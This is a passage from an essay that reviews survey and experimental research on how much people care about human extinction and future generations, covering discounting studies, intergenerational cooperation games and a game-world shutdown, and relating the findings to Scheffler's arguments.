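Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be "relatively fixed". That is possible, but the experiments were poorly suited to showing it. Before extinction should come first by their own standards, people required it to have a certain probability. Thinking about the city reduced the share whose own estimate fell below that level from 75% to 63%, so only about one person in eight crossed the threshold. If each of them had moved a full point on the scale, the average would have risen by about 0.12. That is close to the observed 0.10 and too small for an experiment of this size to detect reliably.

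Priorities also differed much more between the two experiments than within either. The control groups came from the same online platform and answered on the same scale two months apart, but they were more than a point apart, with one leaning towards preventing extinction and the other towards the ordinary issues. People in the first experiment had just read about a risk that would certainly kill everyone if it happened, which may have influenced them. If so, their priorities are less fixed than they seem, even if a lesson in multiplication doesn't change them.

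Judgements about how bad extinction would be look easier to change. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert suggests that people's views may be "relatively unstable", because merely reminding them of the long-term consequences had such a large effect. The contrast with the later experiments may come from the questions, since people can call an outcome worse without giving anything up, but putting extinction first means putting something else second. It may also come from the prompts, since the reminder drew attention to a consideration people had overlooked, whereas the course taught them a way of calculating. Nobody in these studies received the reminder and then ranked extinction against healthcare, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

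The effect of the reminder gives some support to Scheffler's claim that we don't notice our concern for humanity's future. It suggests that many people have a concern that doesn't show up in their first answer. But each participant saw only one version, so the researchers didn't observe anyone changing their mind, and about half or more of those who got the reminder were unmoved by it. The reminder was also about humanity's prospects, and didn't ask people to consider what would become of their own work, friendships and traditions if nobody came after them, which is the kind of reflection Scheffler thinks would surprise us.

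There is more direct evidence that people take humanity's survival for granted. At the end of the 2018 survey, the 395 participants could comment on anything. Forty-nine volunteered that they rarely or never thought about human extinction, and about 94 said they had found the survey thought-provoking. This supports Scheffler's explanation of why the concern would be hard to notice, but it doesn't show that the concern exists, since people also rarely think about things they don't care about.

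Scheffler counts emotional vulnerability as part of valuing, so the best sign of a hidden concern for humanity's future would be strong feeling when people face the prospect of extinction. YouGov asked whether thinking about the end of the world made people feel more excited or more scared. Just over half said neither, 22% said both equally, 17% said scared and 9% said excited. The question was part of a survey about biblical prophecy, so many respondents may have been picturing an event they didn't believe in, or one that promised them eternal life. Their calm is therefore weak evidence against Scheffler, but it doesn't support him either.

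## How many people say they care about future generations, and do they know that others do?

People who feel little at the thought of the world ending can still believe they owe something to future generations. Between 2009 and 2011, four rounds of the Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, asked people whether they agreed that reform was needed to benefit future generations "even if that means making some sacrifices now". *Responsibility to future generations* (Syropoulos, Law and colleagues, 2024) pooled the answers of 109,513 people and found that majorities agreed in 33 of 34 countries. The exception was Latvia, at 48%. Agreement was below 60% in Lithuania and above 70% in every other country.

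These people could agree without giving anything up. The statement leaves open what the reform is, how large the sacrifices are and who makes them, so a pensioner could agree while thinking of bankers' bonuses. Europe was also recovering from a financial crisis, and governments were defending spending cuts in similar words, so some people may have taken it as a question about public debt. Latvia and Lithuania were going through two of the worst recessions in Europe, which may have given people there a clearer idea of what sacrifices meant, but Estonia's recession was about as deep, and more than 70% of Estonians agreed.

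Left-wing and right-wing Europeans were about equally likely to agree (a correlation of 0.03). The researchers had decided in advance to disregard correlations below 0.10, because even trivial ones are statistically significant in such a large sample. Only social standing exceeded that, with people who placed themselves higher in society agreeing slightly more (0.13). In four American samples, conservatives felt somewhat less responsibility to future generations than liberals did (−0.21), but the political divide over responsibility for climate change was about twice as large (−0.45). Syropoulos and colleagues see appealing to people's sense of responsibility to future generations as a promising way to win support for environmental policies. The political differences may also be small because the statements commit people to so little, since nobody has much reason to oppose an unnamed reform.

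Two older Eurobarometer surveys, from 1988 and 2008, asked why people would protect the environment. In one, interviewers noted whether people mentioned future generations unprompted, and in the other, people chose from a list of reasons for tackling climate change. The share who gave future generations as a reason varied much more, from 25% to 79%, depending on the country and the question.

People may care about future generations even if the figure here is low. A woman who says she wants a cleaner river because the present one stinks might readily agree that she also owes clean water to people born in 2150, though that evidently wasn't her first thought. Majorities of 70% or more agree that they care about the future when an interviewer suggests it, but far fewer may have it in mind the rest of the time.

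### Grandchildren or strangers

Scheffler's comparison claim is about strangers, but "future generations" could mean a respondent's own grandchildren. Syropoulos and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whom respondents have in mind. They expected conservatives to accept the idea partly because future generations include the descendants of people alive today, and people of all political views care about their relatives. If that explains the broad agreement, much of the agreement reflects concern for family.

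The same paper reports an experiment with 3,175 Americans. Some wrote a letter to a person born that year, who would be 28 in 2050, about what they could do to give that person a sustainable future. Others wrote about the legacy they wanted to leave, wrote about sacrifices past generations had made, watched a one-minute video about preserving the Grand Canyon, or read a passage from the philosopher William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* arguing that future people count. A control group described their daily routine.

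All five exercises made people feel more responsible to future generations, by between 0.18 and 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. The letter had the largest effect and MacAskill's argument the smallest. Participants also decided how much of a possible $10 prize they would give to a tree-planting charity. The control group offered $3.31 on average, and only the letter clearly increased this, by 49 cents. People responded most to one imaginary person whom they might live to meet, but this could be because writing a letter takes more effort than reading a page.

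Concern for people seems to fade with their distance in time. In four studies with 823 participants, *Moral Future-Thinking* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2023) found that people felt less obligation, less moral concern and less willingness to help the further in the future the beneficiaries would live. *Future Generations Hold the Lowest Moral Standing* (2026) found across 15 studies that people gave future generations less moral concern than they gave to present-day outsiders, animals and plants, even when they could give every group as much as they liked.

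These results fit with the Eurobarometer's large majorities. Most people say that future generations matter but give them low priority, much as Americans called preventing extinction a top priority and then ranked it below healthcare. Scheffler could accept this low ranking, since we can depend on people to whom we feel few obligations. The studies are a greater problem for anyone hoping that most people are already convinced longtermists.

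### Counting longtermists

Some psychologists count longtermists using a questionnaire called the Longtermism Beliefs Scale. It has seven statements, such as "Positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time". Respondents use sliders to rate their agreement with each statement from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). They do this four times, for people living 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 years from now. Researchers average the seven answers for each period.

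To count as a longtermist, a person must average above 75 for the nearest period and stay that high for the other three. Someone who scores 80 for all four periods therefore qualifies, but someone who scores 95, 90, 80 and 70 does not, despite having a higher overall average. The scale is designed to pick out people whose concern is strong and does not depend on how far in the future the period is.

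Syropoulos, Law and colleagues classified 185 of 771 Americans (24%) as longtermists in this way (*Intergenerational concern relates to constructive coping and emotional reactions to climate change*, 2024). Law, Gittle and colleagues found 22.6% in a sample of 1,000 weighted to match the American population (*Mapping and Increasing Americans' Actual and Perceived Support for Initiatives Protecting Future Generations*, 2025).

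The label "longtermist" is too strong for what these people have said. Two other statements on the scale are that we should consider the long-term consequences of our decisions and that there are things we can do to improve the long-term future. Few people would deny either, and none of the seven statements is about making sacrifices or putting the future ahead of the present. The scoring also classes anyone who carelessly drags all 28 sliders to the right as a longtermist.

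An early test of the scale gives another reason for caution. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025), in *Impartial Intergenerational Beneficence*, showed 903 people the statements for one period at a time, in random order. Those who saw 100 years first averaged 6.10 out of 7 for that period, and those who saw 10,000 years first averaged 6.05 for theirs. When seen first, the two periods seemed to matter equally. But when those who had started with 100 years reached 10,000 years, their average fell to 5.52.

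The researchers concluded that people overstate their concern for the distant future when they have nothing nearer to compare it with, so they showed all four periods together from then on. That is reasonable, but four sliders in a row may also prompt people to give four different answers. In either case, a survey that asks only about the distant future can make people look impartial when they have simply agreed that the future matters.

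The scale does predict some things that a tendency to agree with every statement would not. In the study of 771 Americans, longtermists scored lower than other people on contempt for the issue of climate change and on avoiding it. They also reported more sorrow about climate change (5.84 against 4.90 out of 7), more anxiety, guilt and hope, and more concern for the legacy they would leave. In other studies, they showed more support for policies that protect future people.

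These emotions are closer than an opinion alone to what Scheffler means by valuing. But they are about climate change, which also threatens people alive today, so someone may grieve over it without thinking about the year 12,000.

### Generativity

Psychologists were interested in generativity, the concern for later generations that Erikson described, long before they had a scale for longtermism. Parents, teachers and mentors show it when they guide and provide for the next generation. Dan McAdams and his colleagues measure it with the Loyola Generativity Scale, a questionnaire about how people see themselves, including their creativity, commitment to other people and wish to mentor children. Syropoulos and colleagues point out that only three of its items concern effects a person might have after death.

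A high score is therefore weak evidence of concern for distant strangers. A swimming coach who has taught half the children in town might score high without ever thinking about people in the 23rd century. Syropoulos and colleagues describe a study in which young adults who scored high on generativity at 23 and 26 were more environmentally active at 32. This is some evidence that generativity goes with a wider concern, but people can protect the environment for many reasons.

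In another way, generativity is closer to Scheffler's argument than longtermist principles are, because the swimming coach has something she hopes others will carry on. The longtermism scale measures belief in duties to people a million years away, and a person could accept all of those duties without having any project that needs a successor. If Scheffler is right, people high in generativity should find the infertility scenario especially demoralising, whatever they think about the distant future.

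### What people think others think

People might care about humanity's future more than they realise in another sense, which Scheffler doesn't discuss. They might underestimate how many others care. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when many people hold a view that each of them believes is uncommon.

In an early study from 2024, Syropoulos and colleagues asked 457 Americans whether they had a duty to consider how their actions affect future generations. The average answer was 5.48 out of 7. The participants then guessed that 49.9% of Americans consider this duty when deciding how to live. In a second study with 906 people, average agreement was 66.5 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average guess was 57.5%.

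The 66.5 and 57.5 figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that people misjudge each other. The first is participants' average agreement that they have a duty to future generations. It could mean that everybody agrees moderately, or that two-thirds agree completely and the rest not at all. The second is their guess at how many others consider that duty in practice, which can be lower without any mistake because people don't always act on duties they accept. The 906 participants seem to have recognised this, because they guessed that 68% of Americans think it morally right to care about one's impact on future generations.

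Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025), in *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, compared actual and perceived concern more closely. They asked 499 Americans to place the present generation and each of the next 50 inside or outside their circle of moral concern, counting each generation as 25 years. They recorded the last generation each person placed inside. The same people also said how many future generations society and elected officials should consider when making decisions. Another 499 Americans guessed the average answers.

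| Question | Average answer | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| How many future generations deserve some moral concern? | 28 | 21 |
| How many should we consider in collective decisions? | 17 | 13 |
| How many should the government consider? | 16 | 13 |

The guesses were too low each time, by more than chance would explain. Even so, people thought the average American had some moral concern for strangers living five centuries from now.

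The averages also hide a lot of disagreement. The answers to the first question had a standard deviation of 21, compared with about 15 if they had been spread evenly from 0 to 50. Many people must therefore have stopped caring after very few generations, while many others cared about all or nearly all 50. The average of 28 generations doesn't describe a typical American, and someone who pictured an ordinary neighbour instead of working out an average could easily have given a lower number.

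Law, Gittle and colleagues found much larger gaps when they asked about policies. They presented 20 proposals for protecting future generations, and between 70% and 87% of their national sample supported each one. A second sample of 1,000 people underestimated this support by 28 to 46 percentage points, depending on the proposal. Their average guess was about 41%, so they apparently believed that most Americans were against policies that most Americans said they supported. People who are unsure often guess near 50%, which could explain some of the underestimate but would not by itself explain an average below 50%.

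Some of that support is weak. The researchers had chosen the 20 most popular of 50 proposals from a pilot study. Participants had no neutral option, and "somewhat support" counted as support, though people guessing how many others supported a proposal may have had firmer supporters in mind. One proposal was for a committee to make sure that spending on future generations is honest and successful, which is hard to oppose. Another would make federal judges retire at 75, which people can want for reasons unrelated to future generations. Law, Gittle and colleagues acknowledge that some of their wording was idealistic and that support might fall if people knew about the trade-offs.

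Similar gaps exist around the world for climate change. In the Global Climate Change Survey, which covered 125 countries, 69% of people said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, but on average they guessed that only 43% of their compatriots would. *What we think others think and do about climate change* (2025) reports that people in 11 countries underestimated how common pro-climate views were, with the smallest error in Indonesia. According to *Rethinking pluralistic ignorance*, however, people overestimate some kinds of public engagement in climate action and underestimate others. Many people who want to stop global warming may also be thinking of their own old age, not just of future generations.

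### Misjudging others and misjudging ourselves

When people rate themselves more highly than they rate others, they may be underestimating others or flattering themselves. For example, if 80% of motorists call themselves considerate, but motorists guess that only half of other motorists are, the guess may be more accurate than the self-reports.

Law, Young and Syropoulos argue that people are unlikely to be faking concern for the future to conform, since they think others care less than they do. But people also like to appear better than average, and a virtue is more flattering to claim when it seems rare. The participants who thought that 68% of Americans approve of caring about future generations, and that fewer act on it, therefore had a reason to exaggerate their own concern.

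An experiment by Law, Gittle and colleagues also makes it harder to believe that people form these views independently. They showed some of 796 Americans bar charts of how many people supported ten of the policies. This raised the average guess of public support from 52% to 76%. It also raised participants' own support, which averaged 5.03 out of 6 in that group and 4.71 among those who saw no charts. Perhaps participants took other people's agreement as evidence that the policies were good. Some of their opinions probably weren't very firm to begin with, since seeing the charts was enough to change them.

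Scheffler claims that we misjudge how much we ourselves care about humanity's future, which is a separate mistake from misjudging how much others care. People can know how much humanity's survival means to them while wrongly believing that their neighbours are indifferent, or judge their neighbours' opinions correctly without realising how lost they themselves would feel if no more children were born.

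Studies of pluralistic ignorance can't detect people's mistakes about themselves, because they treat what people say about themselves as true and test only their guesses about others. These self-reports may understate how much people's own lives depend on humanity's future, if Scheffler is right. But if people are flattering themselves, the reports overstate their moral concern. Both could be true of the same person, who might exaggerate what she would do for future generations without noticing how much she relies on there being any.

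The two mistakes may still have a common cause. Law, Gittle and colleagues suggest that people have little evidence of what others think about future generations, because they may seldom discuss the subject. If so, they also have few occasions to find out what they themselves think.

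## What do people give up for future generations?

People can agree with a survey statement without giving anything up, so such surveys can't show how much they would sacrifice for future generations. To find out, researchers have asked people to make hypothetical choices, such as whether to save a few lives now or many lives in a century. In other studies, people could keep real money or leave it for somebody else.

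People in these studies often give less weight to benefits that come later, which economists call discounting, but they do so at very different rates. At 3% a year, a benefit loses half its weight in about 23 years and 95% in a century.

### Impatience and distance

Some reasons for discounting have nothing to do with how much people care. A man who would rather have £100 today than £110 next year may expect to be richer by then, or doubt that he will ever get the money. In *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) therefore use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later outcome, and "time preference" only for wanting the same satisfaction sooner just because it is sooner. They found that estimates of people's discount rates ranged from −6% a year to infinity.

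Frederick (2006), in *Valuing future life and future lives*, separates discounting your own future wellbeing from discounting the wellbeing of other people who will be alive later. A person may do one without the other. A smoker who ignores what may happen to his lungs at sixty might care a great deal about people facing floods in 2150, while a woman who saves patiently for her retirement might not care about them at all.

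Philosophers disagree about how deep this difference is. Frederick's dissertation, *Discounting, Time Preference, and Identity*, discusses the view that your later self is as separate from you as another person is. If that view is right, the smoker is neglecting somebody else too. But we would still have to measure the two kinds of neglect separately, because people may treat their later selves much better than they treat strangers.

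Greene (2024), in *Social bias, not time bias*, argues that impatience has little to do with how we treat future generations. Impatience is mainly a dislike of waiting, so someone who would take one cookie now over two in ten hours might choose the two if she were going to be unconscious in between. We likewise won't have to wait through the centuries after our own deaths. Greene thinks we give distant generations less weight because they seem socially remote from us, much as we may give less weight to strangers than to friends.

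Experimenters have tried to vary the two kinds of distance separately. They gave people $7 to divide between themselves and a later participant, and added 50% to whatever people left. People left less when the other participant would come in six months than when he would come the same day. They also left less for a student at another university than for a member of staff at the same one. Social distance clearly mattered, as Greene would expect. The effect of the delay is harder to interpret, because a participant due in six months may seem more remote but may also seem less likely to turn up.

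### Lives now and lives later

Money is a poor measure of concern for future people if they are going to be richer than we are. Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, avoided this problem by asking about lives. They surveyed about 3,000 American households, mostly with questions about pollution. In a typical question, the government could afford only one of two programmes. One would save 100 lives now, and the other would save 200 lives in 25 years. The researchers varied the numbers and the dates to find the point at which people switched from one programme to the other. All the choices were hypothetical.

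The median respondent valued saving one person today as much as saving 45 people in a hundred years. If the weight of a life falls at a constant rate *δ*, this implies a discount rate of about 3.8% a year. A life saved *T* years from now has a weight of e^(−*δT*), so 45 × e^(−100*δ*) = 1, which gives *δ* = ln(45)/100 ≈ 0.038.

| Years until the lives are saved | Lives worth as much as one life today | Implied yearly discount rate |
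|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 16.8% |
| 10 | 3 | 11.2% |
| 25 | 6 | 7.4% |
| 50 | 11 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 45 | 3.8% |

The implied rate falls steeply as the delay gets longer. If people had applied the five-year rate to a century, they would have wanted about twenty million future lives in exchange for each life today.

The highest rates in the table have almost nothing to do with future generations. Nearly everyone whom pollution could kill five years from now is already alive, so a person who prefers to save lives now is choosing among people living today. Only the longer delays involve many people who haven't been born yet, and the implied rates for those delays are much lower.

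Even the century figure would change a lot if a few people had answered differently. When the choice was between saving 100 lives today and 7,000 lives in a hundred years, 47% of people still chose the 100. If another three or four people in every hundred had done the same, the median would have been above 70 lives instead of 45. By contrast, about 10% chose to save fewer people in the future over more people today, and some of them said they felt responsible for later generations.

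The reasons people gave also make it hard to read the rates as a measure of concern. Cropper and colleagues asked people in the Washington area who had always chosen to save lives in the present why they did so. About 31% said that technological progress would provide ways to save people in the future, and 15% said that the future was uncertain. Someone who cares equally about present and future people could give either answer. Another 32% said that one should live day by day, which sounds more like indifference. The researchers realised that people who mentioned technology may not have answered the question as intended, since the number of lives each programme would save was given in the question.

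People with children under 18 at home had higher discount rates for delays of 25 years or more. Cropper and colleagues suggest that parents want to protect their children while they are still children. In the data, a parent with that motive might look like someone who doesn't care about the next generation.

### Changing the question

Shane Frederick got a very different answer by asking about generations instead of years. *Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?* (Graham, Bland and colleagues, 2017) describes his 2003 study, in which Americans chose between saving 300 lives in their own generation and saving 100 each in their own, their children's and their grandchildren's generations. Eighty per cent chose the equal split.

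Cropper's median respondent should have easily chosen to save 300 lives now over the equal split. By her standards, one life today is worth six in 25 years or eleven in 50. If the later generations' benefits come 25 and 50 years from now, the equal split is worth 100 + 100/6 + 100/11, or about 126 present lives, which is less than half of 300.

Graham and colleagues worried that people might choose an equal split because it looks fair, without thinking about how much weight each generation deserves. Between 2013 and 2015, they put similar questions to nearly 10,000 British adults. The first policy would save three million lives in the respondent's own generation, two million in the next and one million in the one after. The second would save none in the respondent's generation and three million in each of the others. The third would save two million in each generation or, in a later version,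 one, two and three million. They then asked the same questions about preventing floods.

| Question | Most for own generation | Nothing for own generation | Third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives, third option equal | 13% | 26% | 54% |
| Lives, third option rising | 23% | 22% | 51% |
| Floods, third option equal | 29% | 26% | 40% |
| Floods, third option rising | 32% | 21% | 40% |

About as many people chose a policy that favoured later generations as had chosen the equal split it replaced, so a simple liking for equal shares can't explain the equal split's popularity. Both policies might have been popular as compromises, though, since each fell between giving your own generation the most and giving it nothing.

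I suspect that many people were also thinking about age. Every policy would start the following year and run for thirty years, and a sixty-year-old's "grandchildren's generation" may already be at primary school. Choosing to save that generation could reflect a common preference for saving the young. Cropper's median respondent thought saving one 20-year-old was worth as much as saving seven 60-year-olds. Age matters less when the harm is to houses and roads, and people were indeed more willing to favour their own generation when asked about floods. Graham and colleagues had chosen floods because they thought the idea of saving children's lives might stir strong emotions.

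People evidently don't have a fixed discount rate for future generations that a survey can measure. Their answers depend on what the question brings to mind, such as a cure for cancer in 2090, fairness, or their own grandchildren. Schubert and colleagues met much the same difficulty when a reminder about long-term consequences doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad.

### Dividing resources over five centuries

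In *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences*, Agneman, Henriks and colleagues (2024) asked 1,615 Swedish adults to divide a fixed amount of resources among people living today, in 2100, in 2300 and in 2500. The resources were imaginary, so participants gave up nothing by being generous. Before the task, the researchers asked them how many children they had or planned to have, and told them how many descendants they could expect over the next 250 years.

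On average, people gave the most to the present generation and less to each later one. Younger people, people with more education and supporters of the Swedish Green Party gave the future a larger share.

The researchers compared several curves with the data, and a quasi-hyperbolic one fitted best. In their version, resources for the present generation have a weight of *α*, and resources for people living *t* years from now have a weight of *β*/(1 + *γt*). Because *β* is smaller than *α*, the weight drops sharply between the present generation and everyone later. It then declines more gradually, at a rate that depends on *γ*. For example, if *α* were 1, *β* were 0.6 and *γ* were 0.002 (invented numbers), then, counting from 2024, people in 2100 would get a weight of about 0.52, people in 2300 about 0.39, and people in 2500 about 0.31.

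If this is how people think, they mainly distinguish between the present generation and later ones. Someone who would not give up much for people in 2100 might still object to those people using up what belongs to people in 2300. This makes sense if self-interest explains most of the initial drop, since the participants belong only to the present generation.

The evidence for this curve is limited, because an exponential curve, which has a constant rate, fitted nearly as well. Agneman and colleagues describe the difference in fit as marginal, and four dates provide little basis for distinguishing two curves. People may also have given less to those living in 2500 because they doubted anyone would be there to receive it, or assumed that people by then would have plenty.

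The researchers also tested whether doing the task affected support for four climate policies. Half of the participants, chosen at random, did the task before rating the policies, and the others did it afterwards. Each policy would raise the price of flights, food, fuel or clothes, and the researchers told participants how much more they would pay, given their own spending. People who did the task first supported the policies about 0.4 points more on a ten-point scale. The difference was clear for every policy except the one on flights.

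The effect was small, about 15% of a standard deviation, but it came from a few minutes' thought. The researchers found clear increases among women and non-binary people and no reliable effect among men. However, a direct test did not establish that the effect differed between the groups.

The experiment also can't show what changed people's minds. Dividing resources between centuries may have made them consider what later generations would need. Or they may have been responding as future great-grandparents, after learning that they could expect dozens of descendants. And people who support a policy in a survey may not be willing to pay for it.

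### Leaving money for the next group

The best evidence that people will give something up for future generations comes from an economic game. In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) recruited Americans online and put them into groups of five, called generations. Each group shared a pool of 100 units, and each member could take up to 20. If the group took 50 units or fewer, the pool refilled for the next group, but if it took more, every later group got nothing. After each round there was an 80% chance that another generation would follow.

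The stakes were real but small. Participants could earn at most a dollar on top of a fixed fee of fifty cents, so someone who took ten units instead of twenty gave up about fifty cents. Only later groups could benefit from this restraint, and they had no way to repay it.

Most people still showed restraint, with about 68% taking ten units or fewer, which was their fair share if the pool was to survive. Yet only four of the 18 games that continued to a second generation still had a pool to share, and by the fourth generation none did.

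A minority could exhaust most of the pools. Suppose that 68% of people take ten units and the rest take twenty. One person taking twenty is enough to exhaust a group's pool, so the pool survives only if all five members take ten. If groups are formed at random, the chance of that is 0.68 to the power of five, or about 15%. In the experiment, four of the twenty original groups (20%) left a pool behind.

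Hauser and colleagues then let some groups vote. Each member proposed an amount, and everyone received the median proposal, so three cooperators could overrule two people who wanted to take everything. All twenty pools in this version survived until the game ended.

Most of the improvement would have happened even if nobody had become more cooperative. If 68% of people vote for ten units and the others for twenty, the chance that at least three out of five vote for ten is about 81%. The share voting for ten also rose, to 88%, which brings the chance to almost 99%. Hauser and colleagues think that voting reassured people who were willing to cooperate but feared that others would make their cooperation pointless.

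A less flattering explanation for the rise from 68% to 88% is that a vote for restraint rarely costs you anything, because it usually doesn't change the result. If 88% of people vote for ten units, the other four members of your group split evenly only about 7% of the time, and only then does your vote cost you fifty cents. Without voting, restraint costs you fifty cents every time. So some of the extra cooperators may have been willing to vote for a sacrifice they wouldn't have made on their own. A post on the Uehiro Centre's blog leaves open whether voting made more people feel responsible for the future or gave people who already did the confidence to act.

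Pools collapsed much more often when two members of each group could ignore the vote and take what they liked. In simulations of longer games based on participants' real decisions, 84% of pools lasted fifteen generations when the vote bound everyone, compared with 1.5% when two members were exempt.

The game is a limited model of concern for the unborn, because its "next generation" was another group of living American internet users. It shows that most people will give up a small sum for anonymous strangers who can't pay them back, and this lack of repayment is one of the things that makes helping future people difficult. But we can't tell from the game whether they would do the same for people who won't exist for a hundred years.

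### Paying for oak trees

Jennifer Jacquet, Manfred Milinski and their colleagues came closer to that in 2013, with larger sums. According to *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013), the Max Planck Society's account of the experiment, players in groups of six each received €40 and decided over ten rounds how much to contribute to a climate account. The account paid for an advertising campaign about climate change. If a group contributed at least €120 in total, each member earned a €45 bonus. If it fell short, it had a 90% chance of losing the bonus.

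The groups differed only in what happened to the bonus. Some groups would receive it in cash the next day, and others seven weeks later. For the rest, the researchers would spend it on planting oak trees, which would absorb carbon dioxide for decades and provide timber for later generations.

| What the bonus paid for | Groups that reached €120 | Average group contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Cash the next day | 7 of 10 | €108 |
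| Cash after seven weeks | 4 of 10 | €83 |
| Oak trees | 0 of 11 | €57 |

The result is discouraging, and Milinski called it "a disaster", but the comparison between cash and trees exaggerates how little people cared, because cooperating for cash didn't require generosity. If all six players contributed €20, each kept the other €20 and received the €45 bonus, for a total of €65. If nobody contributed, each kept €40 and had a one-in-ten chance of the bonus, for an average of €44.50. So even a purely selfish player would contribute his share if he trusted the others to do the same. When the bonus was spent on trees, the same contribution left him with €20 instead of €40.

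The amount people gave when they had nothing to gain is more informative. The average of €57 per group comes to €9.50 per player, or nearly a quarter of the money, although some players may have been giving to support the advertising campaign rather than the trees.

The Long Now Foundation also notes that the trees were a different kind of benefit from the cash. A player might care about people in 2100 but doubt that a few oaks would help them much. So we can't attribute the whole difference in results between cash and trees to the fact that later generations would benefit.

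The target also made failure more likely. A player who sees after several rounds that the group is far behind has little reason to keep paying, even if she cares about the trees. In Edge's *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation*, Jacquet reports that many people contributed at first, and that one group reached €116. She finds this promising because the players were anonymous and couldn't reward or punish one another. Future people can't return a favour, as *Positive reputation for altruism toward future generations* points out, so the reward for helping them may have to be the good opinion of our contemporaries.

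Groups can fail like this even when all the benefits go to the players. In a newer climate game by Milinski and Stefania Innocenti, players could keep their remaining money only if the group reached its target. The Max Planck Society's *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection* reports that even repeated climate damage didn't reliably make groups cooperate more. If people can't always work together to protect their own money, their failure to plant oaks is weaker evidence that they don't care about future generations.

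Self-interest still makes a difference. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density*, Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021) gave some players of an intergenerational game a 50% chance of being in the next generation themselves. Those players generally left more behind, except when the researchers also played recordings of people chatting. The researchers think the recordings made the group seem larger and each player's chance of benefiting seem smaller.

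### Leaving something behind

The wish to leave something behind can also give people a personal reason to help later generations they don't expect to meet. Agneman and colleagues cite a growing body of research on how this wish affects environmental behaviour. It includes work by Zaval, Markowitz and Weber on protecting the environment for the sake of one's legacy, and by Hurlstone and colleagues, who found that getting players to think about their legacies reduced discounting in the climate game.

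The effect on what people will pay is sometimes too small to detect. In the letter-writing experiment by Syropoulos and colleagues, the people who wrote about their legacy instead didn't clearly give more to charity. Writing about how you want to be remembered focuses your attention on yourself, and many ways of being remembered do nothing for the climate.

Bequests may be a smaller sacrifice for the future than they seem. Money is no use to its owner after she dies, so leaving it to someone costs her only what she could have spent on herself while alive. Much of what people leave may also be savings they kept in case they lived to a hundred. A woman who dies at eighty with a paid-off house and a healthy bank balance may have been insuring herself against old age, in which case her will shows whom she preferred to have what was left. To tell how much she gave up for her heirs, we would need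 to know what she would have spent if she had known when she would die.

### Weak concern or blocked concern

People say that future generations matter but do little for them. They may not care very much, or they may care a lot but something stops them from acting on it. Commonly suggested obstacles are free riding, uncertainty about the future, and the fact that distant people rarely come to mind.

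Free riding is the best supported of these. In Hauser and colleagues' game, most people were willing to leave enough for the next group, but a minority took so much that the pools ran out. Someone who saw only the empty pools would have concluded that nobody cared. We make the same mistake if we infer from rising carbon emissions that hardly anyone is willing to make sacrifices for people in the next century.

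The evidence on uncertainty is mixed. Many of Cropper's respondents mentioned it, or mentioned future technology. But Hauser and colleagues tried lowering the chance that another generation would exist from 80% to 70% and 60%, and under voting, each ten-point drop made a pool only about 4.6 percentage points less likely to survive. A moderate risk that their restraint would benefit nobody deterred few people, at least when the sums were small and they knew the odds. Real uncertainty about the year 2200 is much greater, and nobody knows the odds.

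Agneman's task and the letter to a child both suggest that people will do more for the future after thinking about it, but the increases were small. If people had a powerful concern for the future that they rarely thought about, we should expect these exercises to have a larger effect. A few minutes might not be enough to bring out the full concern, but then we have no evidence of how strong it is.

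The studies with real money don't settle the matter either, because being generous cost so little. Giving up fifty cents shows that most people have some concern for strangers who come after them, but not whether they would accept a lower pension or give up flying. When Jacquet and colleagues raised the price to €20 each and left free riding possible, every group fell short. A useful experiment would let groups take a binding vote on sacrificing several hundred euros for people who haven't been born. If most people voted for the sacrifice, we could say that their concern was strong and that they had lacked a way to act on it together.

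For now, I think the evidence fits a widespread but modest concern for future generations that people often fail to act on because they can't rely on one another. This concern is weaker than the large majorities in opinion surveys suggest, but stronger than the empty pools suggest.

These studies also measure concern about how well later people will live, whereas Scheffler's argument is about whether there will be any. In all of them, humanity carries on whatever the participants decide. A player who keeps his €40 leaves the next century with fewer oak trees, but he has no reason to think that his work or his friendships have lost their point. He might give up far more than €20 to prevent human extinction, but a game about oak trees can't measure that.

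## How do people behave when they expect no future?

Scheffler finds it plausible that an infertile world would be one of "apathy, anomie, and despair", in which social solidarity wore away. No published study seems to have asked participants how they would live in his doomsday or infertility scenarios. Schubert and colleagues described mass sterilisation to participants, but asked only how bad it would be. The nearest evidence comes from people who lost, or expected to lose, a smaller or less certain future.

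People who expect no future might become apathetic about everything, or they might drop only the projects that need a long future and go on enjoying music and meals. They might also turn to one another, as Wolf expects when she says the last generation could still care for and comfort people.

People may also drop long-range projects for a reason unrelated to meaning. In the economic model of *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), people who might all die soon want to consume early. A higher risk of extinction makes them more impatient in every case the paper considers. The risk of their own deaths has a weaker effect, because having children can partly make up for it. So a man who stops saving because he expects a catastrophe may find life as meaningful as ever, but want to spend his money before it happens.

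### The last days of an online world

ArcheAge is a South Korean online fantasy game in which players build houses, farm, trade, sail and fight. Before its release, the developer ran several trials for a limited number of testers. The fourth trial lasted eleven weeks and had 81,174 players. When it ended, the developer deleted every character and everything the characters owned. Kang, Blackburn and colleagues analysed 275 million records from that trial in *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped* (2017).

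The share of their wealth that players spent stabilised after the fourth week and, if anything, fell slightly towards the end. The researchers had expected players to spend their savings as the end approached, which is also what impatient people would do. The overall mix of activities didn't change dramatically.

Individual players did change their behaviour. Kang and colleagues took the 22,945 people who had logged in on at least five days and compared each person's last day with their earlier ones. About 41% did something unusually often or unusually rarely on the last day. Those who stayed until the end completed fewer quests, gained fewer levels and changed their characters' abilities less. They exchanged more messages, traded more items and formed more groups. They also made more items, perhaps because they had nothing left to lose if an attempt failed.

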